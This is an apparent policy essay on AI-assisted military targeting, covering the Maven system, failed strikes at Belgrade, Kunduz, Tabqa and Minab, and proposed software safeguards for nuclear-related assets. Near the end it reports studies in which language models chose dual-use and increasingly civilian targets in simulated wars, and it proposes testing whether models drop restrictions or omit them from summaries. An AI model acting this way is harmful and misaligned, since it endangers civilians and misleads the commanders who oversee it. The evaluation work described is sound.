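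The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but could lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is easier to defend and is a fair reply to claims that better technology has made strikes safer. The Pentagon has the records to test those claims properly by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same places and months.

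### How readily people accept machine advice

Reviewers who have enough time can still defer to the software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House has warned about users who fail to double-check AI recommendations. Several recent experiments have measured how people respond to such recommendations.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers a series of images marked hostile or not, then asked them to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire on it. A robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, most volunteers changed their answers to match. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

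The volunteers had good reason to doubt their own memories, and nobody had told them the advice was random. A team with two hours and its own intelligence reports would be much better able to disagree with the software than they were, but a planner with 14 seconds would be in a position more like theirs.

Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues tested time pressure more directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), which had people solve logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance, and those who tended to rely on it too much responded differently from those who did not. A military might therefore improve target reviews by testing reviewers for this tendency before assigning them, although skill at logic puzzles may not carry over to targeting.

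Reviewers who take a short introductory course on AI could be more likely to accept its bad advice than reviewers who take none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while people with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much. That tendency leveled off among people who knew more.

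All three studies used members of the public, who had no careers or lives at stake. Targeting staff know more about the subject, but they work for commanders who want the strikes to go ahead. The experiments are good evidence that overreliance happens, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it would happen in a wartime headquarters.

### Israeli, Russian and Chinese systems

More is publicly known about Israel's systems than about Russia's or China's. In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a nongovernmental organization,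 said Israel had also used Palantir's technology directly in attacks on Gaza. Palantir denied this (Akcan, Oran and Karahacioglu, 2026, *Palantir AI technologies used in Israeli attacks, say reports*).

Russian forces were striking about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems, according to a CSIS analysis that SoylentNews summarizes. The data these systems collect goes into two AI platforms, Platform-GNS and Avtomat. It is unclear from this description whether either platform proposes targets or what checks Russian officers apply.

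China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its targeting software has no combat record. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which China would use big data and AI to find key vulnerabilities in the American military system and then strike them. If Chinese software ranked those vulnerabilities by how many American forces depend on them, satellites that support both missile warning and conventional missile defense could appear near the top, for the same reason relay B did.

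## Four strikes in which the safeguards failed

Protections can also fail when reviewers have plenty of time. Between 1999 and 2026, American forces bombed an embassy, a hospital, a dam and a school, all types of places that their own rules protect. None was a nuclear-related asset, and only the school was bombed after the military adopted Maven. But each strike went wrong in a way that could also lead to an attack on a warning radar or a launcher that political leaders had decided to spare.

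### Belgrade: an embassy missing from the databases

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs. The New York Times (2026) reports that the strike killed three Chinese citizens and that the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented the official American explanation in Beijing that June. CIA officers knew the arms agency's street address, but they estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets and picked the wrong building. Reviewers caught neither this mistake nor a second one in the databases they used to check targets. The databases should have exposed the first mistake, but they still placed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996, although American diplomats had visited the new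 building.

Part of the review was circular. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that reviewers had checked the proposed target against a database entry that analysts had created from the same faulty coordinates. He called database maintenance "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and said it had suffered because his staff was spread thin.

Adding reviewers helps much less when they all rely on the same record. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If they work from separate sources, an error gets past all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all consult one record and make the same mistakes, an error gets through 20% of the time, the same as with one reviewer. When the record is wrong, as in Belgrade, the error may get through every time.

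One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency and raised his doubts with the military a few days before the strike. He didn't know it was an embassy, so he could not tell anyone how serious the mistake would be.

The safeguards failed in Belgrade because the people who checked the target did not know what the building was used for. The same could happen to a relay that carries nuclear orders if no database records that role. The staff could follow every step of the targeting cycle correctly and still destroy the relay.

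China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. President Bill Clinton apologized and the United States paid compensation, but China's foreign minister told Pickering that the explanation was unconvincing, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. A mistake about a relay's secret nuclear role might be easier to believe than one about an embassy's public address, but China would have to judge the explanation while at war with the United States.

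### Kunduz: a list that stayed on the ground

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a trauma center in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders. The charity counted 42 dead. It had given the military the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East and Afghanistan, published a redacted investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early to help troops they believed were under fire, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list loaded. An equipment failure then stopped the aircraft from sending or receiving electronic messages, which removed the easiest way to supply the missing information in flight.

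The crew's intended target was a nearby compound that the Taliban had seized. The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at the aircraft, so they moved farther away. At that distance, the targeting system was less accurate and pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a building that fit the verbal description from the ground and chose the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, the system pointed to the correct compound, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

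The military had one more chance to prevent the attack. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram about a minute before firing. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates were on it. Doctors Without Borders telephoned about 12 minutes after the firing began, and it took the headquarters another 17 minutes to understand what was happening. The military disciplined 16 people.

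The hospital was on the right list, but the crew did not receive the restriction in a form they could use. The same could happen with a nuclear-related asset if the restriction is newer than the mission. If a president puts a relay off limits at noon, an aircraft that took off at eleven has the old list, and jamming may prevent an update. An ally may have a different list, or none.

The failure could also occur if the restricted list and the crew use different coordinates for the same site. For example, the list might give the center of a large radar complex, while the crew reports the coordinates of a generator building 400 meters away. If the headquarters searches for restricted sites within 300 meters of the reported coordinates, it will miss the complex, even though destroying the generators would shut down the radar.

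### Tabqa: an emergency exception

The Tabqa dam holds back a large reservoir on the Euphrates in Syria. An American special operations unit bombed the dam on March 26, 2017, while the Islamic State held it. Dave Philipps, Azmat Khan and Eric Schmitt revealed the details in a 2022 New York Times article, *A Dam in Syria Was on a "No-Strike" List. The U.S. Bombed It Anyway*.

A strike on a protected dam normally required approval from much higher in the chain of command, but former officials told the Times that the unit, Task Force 9, used a shortcut reserved for emergencies. Specialists from DIA, which manages the target database, had also advised against bombing the dam because its failure could drown tens of thousands of people downstream. The attack disabled equipment that controlled the water, and the reservoir rose until enemies in the civil war agreed to a short truce so that engineers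 could work. Workers found an unexploded American bunker-busting bomb deep inside the dam.

Central Command gave a different account. It acknowledged dropping three 2,000-pound bombs but said they hit towers attached to the dam, not the dam itself. It said it had approved limited strikes on the towers in advance, after analysis found they were unlikely to damage the dam's structure, and that the operation kept the Islamic State from using the dam as a weapon. It denied that the task force had sidestepped procedures. The public evidence does not establish who approved what, but the damage to the control equipment suggests that striking the towers put the dam at greater risk than Central Command implied.

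If the former officials are right, the protection failed because the task force invoked an exception. A commander near the Chinese coast could also invoke an exception to strike a launcher that seemed about to fire. The claim that it was about to fire might be true, but the officer who makes it usually also wants the strike, and no one can check it until after the launcher has been destroyed.

If Central Command is right, the protection covered the dam but not the towers. A restriction on striking a warning radar could have the same gap if it omitted the cooling plant that keeps the radar working.

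### Minab: a school in a military file

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Anyone who compared satellite images could have seen the site change. In CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, images from 2013 show the building inside the compound, and images from 2016 show it with a fence around it and a separate entrance. An image from December 2025, about two months before the strike, shows dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard. The New York Times found that nearby watchtowers had also been removed and the walls painted blue and pink. The school also had a website,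 as the headline of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* states.

Officials who described the preliminary findings to The New York Times said Central Command officers created the target coordinates using outdated data supplied by DIA, which still classified the school as a military target.

In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital tool that had no connection to the target database. In a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, about two dozen U.S. senators cited press reports that the military reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked in a separate letter what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target. The question matters because the analyst's correct note was evidently not enough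 to get the database updated.

It isn't clear whose job it was to correct the record. A person quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said it was probably up to either DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. Other people familiar with the strike gave the Post conflicting accounts of what the military thought it was attacking. One said a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

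The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 already showed a soccer pitch and play markings, so the reported age of the military's images does not fully explain the mistake. Either those images were older than the 2018 ones, or the people who looked at them did not recognize the school.

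Death counts vary. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, and Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian figures are higher but inconsistent. State media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, 182 in all, while Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gave a total of 175 in November.

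### Warnings that commanders set aside

In July 2026, CNN reported that the military's targeting systems had contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved strikes anyway (Straight Arrow News, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*). Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" while rushing to build target lists, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

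These warnings were about the age of the records, and none is reported to have identified the site as a school. A commander who dismissed one was therefore accepting an unknown risk, and may have dismissed many others without harm.

Analysts had been updating records before the war but did not finish. According to Aydogan (2026), they started with mobile targets and sites that posed a greater threat, which left fixed places like the school largely unchecked. That order is a poor way to catch buildings whose use has changed, though it makes sense if the main danger is that targets have moved.

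Nobody has published the number of records with warnings, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of how much work commanders may have skipped. If 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets had warnings in their records, and an analyst needed two hours to recheck each, the work would take 600 hours, or one 12-hour day for 50 analysts. The real number may have been much larger, and some checks would have needed new images. Still, the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

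For a nuclear-related asset, the overridden warning might be an escalation-risk flag on a radar's record. The commander would know more than the officers who approved the Minab strike, because the flag would specify the danger. But if the same screen also showed hundreds of warnings about old photographs, the commander could easily override the flag too.

The order in which analysts updated the records would also be a problem for nuclear-related assets. Early in a war with China, analysts would probably check the records on mobile missile launchers first and leave those on fixed relays and radars for later. A relay could also begin to carry nuclear orders without its buildings looking any different, whereas in Minab a playground showed that the site's use had changed.

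However, DIA might keep better records on China. The New York Times reported that China and North Korea had been among the agency's main concerns, while Iran's navy had not. An old error is less likely to remain in a file that many analysts read.

### The missing civilian-harm review

The Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. About 200 people once did this work. Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of positions to help with the war.

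No member of the team reviewed the school before the strike. The Pentagon officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times attributed this partly to the staff cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

The cuts greatly reduced the time available to review each target. Ten people working 40 hours a week for three weeks could have spent 72 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person working the same hours could have spent about seven minutes. A reviewer might notice a playground in seven minutes, but might still miss it in 72 if they saw only old images. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error.

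A civilian-harm team would do little to protect a warning radar, because it looks for civilians and protected buildings. Leaders who want someone to look for escalation risks have to assign that task separately. They should also make the review compulsory, since an optional one is easy to drop in the week before a war.

### Were people or software to blame?

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect when the intelligence behind a target was stale or inconsistent, according to the same officials. It is unclear why. Palantir said in the Los Angeles Times article that it was not responsible for data quality or for spotting flaws in the data, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often form their own ideas about what such software does. After the strike,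 Palantir added checks for inconsistent intelligence.

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which they described as a common kind of wartime human error. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said feeding current data into a model had always been the biggest challenge, and that catching bad targets is "what targeteers are paid to do."

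The later accounts mostly fit this view. The 2019 note, the old record and the dismissed warnings were human failures, and so was relying on Maven for a check it did not perform. There is no evidence that the software malfunctioned. But the staff who used it are not solely to blame. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven reduced hours of work on the target list to several minutes. Someone who spends hours with a list has more chances to question an entry, and the military apparently removed that time without adding another check.

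Almost everything known about the causes comes from people who spoke anonymously, some of whom may want to shift the blame to another office. The Pentagon had not published its findings by early December. Investigators submitted a report to Central Command in April, and in October officials were planning to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Drafts of the annual defense bill in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release the report.

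Bloomberg first published the detailed September account of Maven and the staff cuts, in an article the Los Angeles Times also ran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* credits the account to The Washington Post. In findings published the same month, United Nations investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence."

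The secrecy may also have kept the military from learning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that only a handful of officers could see what investigators learned in interviews, while other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. DIA had not received a request for the in-depth assessment it almost always produces after a notable strike, and a US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace it. If a strike destroyed a nuclear relay by mistake, commanders would need to know within hours, before another crew used the same faulty record.

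### What automation changes

All four kinds of failure are older than AI-assisted targeting. The strike at Tabqa took place a month before the Pentagon set up Project Maven. Even dismissed warnings had a precedent in Belgrade, where an officer's doubts did not stop the mission.

Automation could help most with the kind of failure that occurred at Kunduz. Software can check coordinates against thousands of protected sites in less than a second, without the distractions a person faces in the minute before a gunship fires. It would still need a working link to the crew and a list that includes the asset. Connecting more data sources does not guarantee a complete list, since Maven's many sources apparently did not include the analyst's note about the school.

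A site's unknown nuclear role is harder to catch than a misidentified civilian building. A program that compared target records with recent images and public business listings would have had a good chance of finding the school in Minab. It might also have found the embassy in Belgrade, which was not hidden. But a relay's nuclear role does not appear in public listings. Software could also make the problem worse by spreading a wrong label to more databases.

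Emergency exceptions depend mainly on who has authority. Software does not change that, but it can change how often commanders use the exceptions. If they invoke one for every 200 strikes, a campaign of 20 strikes a day produces one exception every ten days, and a senior official could question the commander about each. At 1,000 strikes a day, there are five exceptions a day. The share of strikes that use an exception might also rise, because better sensors find more targets that will be gone in a few minutes, and claims of urgency are most plausible for those targets.

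Of the failures in these strikes, automation is most likely to worsen the overriding of warnings. It creates more targets, and so more warnings, and leaves staff less time to resolve them. It also gives them an excuse to proceed without resolving a warning, as in Central Command, where some staff thought that Maven was already checking for bad data. The evidence for this comes from one strike and a set of anonymous accounts, but the experiments on how people defer to machine advice support the same conclusion.

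### A school is not a radar

These comparisons fail in one important respect, because a warning radar is a lawful target, whereas a functioning school is lawful to attack only if the enemy is using it for military purposes. Once someone establishes that a target is a school, it normally comes off the list. Establishing that a radar is used to detect nuclear attack doesn't settle whether to strike it, because a commander can accept that fact and still want to destroy it.

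Better information would therefore have prevented the strikes in Belgrade, Kunduz and Minab, but it might not prevent a strike on the radar. Tabqa is the closest parallel, because the task force knew it was bombing a dam. The dispute is over how much danger it could accept and who had the right to decide. The dam held, but that does not prove the risk was small, just as Russia's restrained response to the attacks on its radars does not prove that those attacks were safe.

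The other side also has less incentive to disclose its nuclear sites than its civilian ones. A government usually wants its enemy to know where its schools and hospitals are, and Doctors Without Borders sent the Americans its coordinates for the same reason. A government may want its enemy to spare a nuclear relay but will rarely reveal where it is, so the attacker has to learn of the site's nuclear role through intelligence.

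Errors of this kind are also less likely to be discovered. After Minab, there were grieving parents, missile fragments and videos, and within two weeks journalists had reported that the United States was probably responsible. A strike on a remote radar might kill a few soldiers and break no law. Nobody would have a legal duty to investigate whether it had frightened the enemy's leaders, and only the enemy would know.

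## Building the restriction into targeting software

Engineers could build several safeguards into software such as Maven, each addressing a particular way a strike can go wrong. Nearly all of them depend on someone having recorded the target's nuclear role, or at least having left evidence of it in data the software can access.

### Matching the list to the site

A filter can remove restricted targets before the software ranks the rest, so that no plan depends on destroying them. It addresses the failure at Kunduz, where the hospital was on the no-strike list but nobody checked the crew's coordinates against the list in time.

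The filter fails if it does not recognize a target as part of a restricted site, for example because a radar's generator building has its own record. To catch such targets, the list must include the outline of the whole site.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the list does not load. If a missing list and a search without matches both produce an empty screen, a planner will take either as permission. A safer program would not rank any targets until it had loaded the list, and would show the list's date next to the results. Networks are likely to fail in a war, so each headquarters would need a local copy and a limit on its age.

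### Holding old records

An automatic hold would block a strike if nobody had reviewed the target's record since a set date. At Minab, the hold would have required someone to recheck the site before commanders could strike.

A strict age limit creates a lot of work. If analysts check each record against images every five years and spread the checks evenly, a one-year limit would put 80% of records on hold on the first day of a war, and a three-year limit would put 40% on hold. A staff with 800 of its 1,000 targets on hold would soon get the limit changed. It makes more sense to set a limit of a few months for a missile brigade, which can change its weapons quickly, and several years for a dam.

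Analysts can also easily renew a review date without new evidence. If the earlier reviews of the Minab site reset the date on its record, an age limit might have allowed the strike. The software should therefore measure a record's age from the newest evidence the analyst attached, so that a record reviewed using a seven-year-old image would still count as seven years old.

### Who can clear a flag

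A commander who wants a strike should not decide alone whether to ignore a warning about it. The software could let only an office outside the command, such as the secretary of defense's, clear an escalation-risk flag. Each clearance would cover one target and expire after a few hours. This would address the dismissed warnings at Minab and, if the former officials' account is right, the emergency shortcut at Tabqa.

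The lock stops only strikes ordered through the software. An officer could read the coordinates to a crew over the radio, or open a second record for the same site without the flag. The outside office might also approve every request. A defense secretary who found the arrangement slow could give the permission back to the command with one order.

The government has to control this restriction itself. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A block on strikes against nuclear-related assets would probably conflict with that order if Palantir or a model developer imposed it on its own initiative, but a flag under the secretary's control would not.

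### Exclusion zones

Mission-planning software can reject any aimpoint inside a protected area, which helps when the list is correct but never reaches the crew. Engineers can also load the zone into a weapon that chooses its own targets, so that it will not attack anything inside. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) already requires something similar. These weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intend. If they cannot, they must break off or get further input from an operator.

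Jamming forces planners to draw larger no-strike zones. If a protected site has a radius of one kilometer and jamming can throw off a weapon's position estimate by two kilometers, the zone needs a radius of three kilometers. That zone covers nine times the area of the site, which gives the enemy more room to shelter conventional forces. A weapon launched before planners drew the zone may not have its coordinates.

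Mobile launchers can drive out of any no-strike zone around their base. Planners could instead program a weapon not to attack certain types of launcher, but it would have to recognize them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the outlet that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. A safer rule for weapons that choose their own targets is to allow attacks only in listed areas, so that planners can leave out the areas where nuclear-capable brigades might be.

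### Hiding the reason for a flag

A flag that reads only "call this office before striking" can protect an asset whose nuclear role is too secret to put in the target folder.

The main objection is that flagging a relay reveals that it may be important. Even if the agency flagged four ordinary relays as decoys, a spy who could read the database would have a one-in-five chance of picking the one that matters. Using the same wording for every secret hold, including those that protect a tapped cable or an agent working nearby, would make that relay harder to identify without creating false warnings. A spy could also nominate every relay as a target and note which ones the software held, so the software should limit and record such searches.

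Planners who do not know why a target is flagged may assume that the flag is bureaucratic and press for an exception. The office that takes their calls therefore needs people on duty at all hours who are cleared to know the reason.

### Logging every override

An override log records who cleared a warning, when and why, and what the screen showed at the time. People usually read the log after the strike, so it is mainly useful for later strikes. It can feed the running total of damage to the enemy's nuclear forces and reveal differences between headquarters. If one headquarters clears 40 of its 50 flagged targets and another clears five of 50, someone should ask why, although the first may simply have better intelligence.

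Logs fail when nobody reads them or when every entry gives the same reason, such as "operational necessity", which would be true of almost any strike in a war. An office outside the command should read a sample of entries each day and be able to suspend an officer's access.

### Software that rereads the intelligence

Palantir reportedly added such checks to Maven after Minab, but there appear to be no public figures on how many errors they catch or how many false alarms they raise.

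With such checks, software could compare old and new satellite images of every target before people review it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people usually reviewed targets that planners had selected in advance 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and asked for a computer comparison of the images only if they noticed something odd. A reviewer who noticed nothing would not have asked for the comparison that could have revealed the school's new walls.

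Some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. To protect a nuclear relay, the software would instead have to search analysts' notes, free-text remarks and duplicate records for any mention of a nuclear role. It could find a role recorded in the wrong place, but it could not read secret material its users were not cleared to see.

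The software should be able to add a hold but never remove one. Then a false alarm causes a delay, and a missed warning leaves the target no less protected than before, unless people stop checking because they think the software has already checked.

### What US policy requires

The Pentagon does not clearly require any of these safeguards for nuclear-related assets. It first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," realistic testing, and data sources that relevant staff can audit, but it does not mention nuclear-related targets.

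The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, a drone with orders to destroy any DF-26 it finds would be autonomous, because a particular model of vehicle does not count as a specific group.

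Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before development, and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The under secretary for policy, whom Acton suggested making responsible for escalation, is always one of the reviewers. But the review covers law, reliability and risks to "non-targets," and in this example the DF-26 is the target. The U.S. Department of Defense also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against something commanders did not intend to attack, so if the drone destroys a nuclear-armed DF-26 as ordered, it has worked correctly under the directive, however Beijing reacts.

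The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Maven proposes targets but does not strike them, so the directive appears not to cover it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring more testing, but reviewers would still not have to answer any question about nuclear-related assets.

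Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, and there is no public report that the Pentagon has issued the new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). It is hard to tell how well the existing rules work because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

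Congress may add its own rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A person with that authority could still approve a strike on a warning radar.

The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for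 critical operational decisions. Outsiders cannot check whether the new doctrine protects nuclear-related assets, because the latest public edition is from 2018.

The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, also cover decision-support software, but they are not binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes a survey of officials on 10 military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were in early stages, which may explain part of this. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions, so the Pentagon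 may struggle to find people to read override logs.

### Planting restricted targets in exercises

A military can test its safeguards by planting known restricted targets in an exercise and counting how many receive final approval without the required authority. Testers add radars and launchers with known nuclear roles to a realistic target list, then give the list to staff who do not know which entries were planted. Airports similarly test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

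The planted targets should test different ways the software could miss a restriction. One might have its nuclear role recorded only in a free-text remark, and another might be on the restricted list under slightly different coordinates. The president could restrict a third after the aircraft have taken off. Testers should also plant ordinary radars that look similar, because software that held every target would otherwise get a perfect score. They should work on a separate copy of the target database, since a fake record with real coordinates could get someone killed.

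A test without any misses is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The real rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that.

| Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Expected misses in 200 restricted nominations at that rate | Chance of at least one miss |
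|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 20 | nearly 100% |
| 300 | about 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |

Even after 300 trials without a miss, the staff could still expect to wrongly strike two restricted targets in a campaign where 200 are nominated. One miss in the test would raise the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers made 300 cases by copying 10 radars 30 times each, and all the copies of each radar passed or failed together, they would effectively have run 10 trials. The upper bound would then be about 26%.

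A computer can test the filter alone on thousands of cases overnight, but testing the human reviewers takes much longer. If one in 20 of the targets they see is planted, they have to review 6,000 targets to complete 300 trials. At two hours per target, that would take ten teams 50 days, working around the clock. Testers could use fewer cases, but they would learn less about the reviewers, who may be the weakest part of the system.

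The testers would also have to repeat much of the test whenever the software changed. Trump's memorandum orders the Pentagon to adopt new models quickly and from several companies, so the staff might switch models soon after the testers had finished with the last one.

### Do language models keep to restrictions?

Researchers have begun to test language models on military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 commercial and open-source models with questions in 12 categories, based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. The models differed substantially in how well they followed the rules, and the researchers found systematic failures.

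A good score would be weak evidence that a model won't propose strikes on nuclear-related assets. A warning radar is a lawful target, so a model could know the law of war perfectly and still propose striking it. Answering questions about a rule is also easier than following it through a long planning session while the user reports heavy losses.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to those conditions because it measures which targets models choose over several turns of a simulated conflict. Every model consistently chose dual-use targets in every region. "Dual-use" here has its usual legal meaning of both civilian and military, so the result does not show how the models treat nuclear-related assets. As the simulation went on, the models chose civilian targets at a higher rate, and estimated civilian casualties rose. The choice of model affected the risk more than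 the region did. Testers should therefore examine the model that a staff will use, and include the later stages of long sessions.

Neither study appears to test whether a model follows a restricted target list. To test this directly, researchers could give a model several relays, mark one as restricted, and ask for a plan to disrupt the enemy's air defenses. They would count how often the model proposed targeting the restricted relay or the power station that supplies it, and how often it omitted the restriction from a summary. They would then repeat the test while the simulated commander lost ships and demanded faster results.

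It would be safer to enforce the restriction with ordinary code than to rely on the model to follow it. Code can remove a restricted relay from the options every time, whatever the model recommends. This matters more as the Pentagon connects several models. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in June that it was building "an interoperable network of AI agents," according to NDTV. If five agents pass a plan along and each preserves a restriction 99% of the time, the restriction survives all five only about 95% of the time. The final step should check the plan against the original list, not against what the last agent passed on.

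### When a hold costs lives

If a review takes two hours and a launcher fires after 40 minutes, sailors may die because their own government's rule delayed the strike. Hegseth raised a similar concern in a September 2026 memo on defenses against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using those defenses, and every rejection of a request must include a signed explanation. The memo does not cover strikes on missile launchers, but a commander under fire would find its reasoning persuasive.

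Militaries can shorten holds by reviewing launchers before fixed radars, and they can use a drone to track a launcher during its review. If a reviewer does not answer within 20 minutes, the software should send the request to a more senior official instead of approving the strike. Some launchers will still escape, and some of those will kill people. Leaders who adopt the rule are accepting those deaths to reduce the chance of a nuclear war, and they should admit this before the war starts.

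Signed explanations are a good idea if they are required for approvals as well as refusals. If only refusals require one, a tired official has a reason to approve to avoid writing it.

### Allies with different lists

A lock in American targeting software would not restrict an ally's missiles. If Japan or South Korea fought alongside the United States, its target list could include a relay that Washington had decided to spare. The United States could give its allies a map of areas to avoid without explaining why, but each recipient would make a leak more likely.

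A cryptographic method called private set intersection might help. It lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Each government could convert its list into one-kilometer map squares and learn only which squares were on both lists. An ally could cheat by submitting every square in China, which would reveal the whole American list, so the two governments would have to limit how many squares each could submit.

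This works only with an ally that wants to cooperate, and it would not have stopped Ukraine's attacks on Russia's warning radars.

### Commanders who need an exception

The software should include an exception procedure, because without one commanders would find ways around the restriction and nobody would have a record of what they did. Two named officers could request a strike on one restricted target, with a stated reason and a short time limit, and the software would immediately notify the secretary of defense's office.

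The hardest case is a headquarters that has lost contact with Washington. The hold on a warning radar should usually stay in place, because the radar cannot fire at anyone. The president could authorize the commander in advance to strike a launcher if sensors have detected that launcher firing. An exercise should test both cases, with the link down and the staff under pressure to strike.
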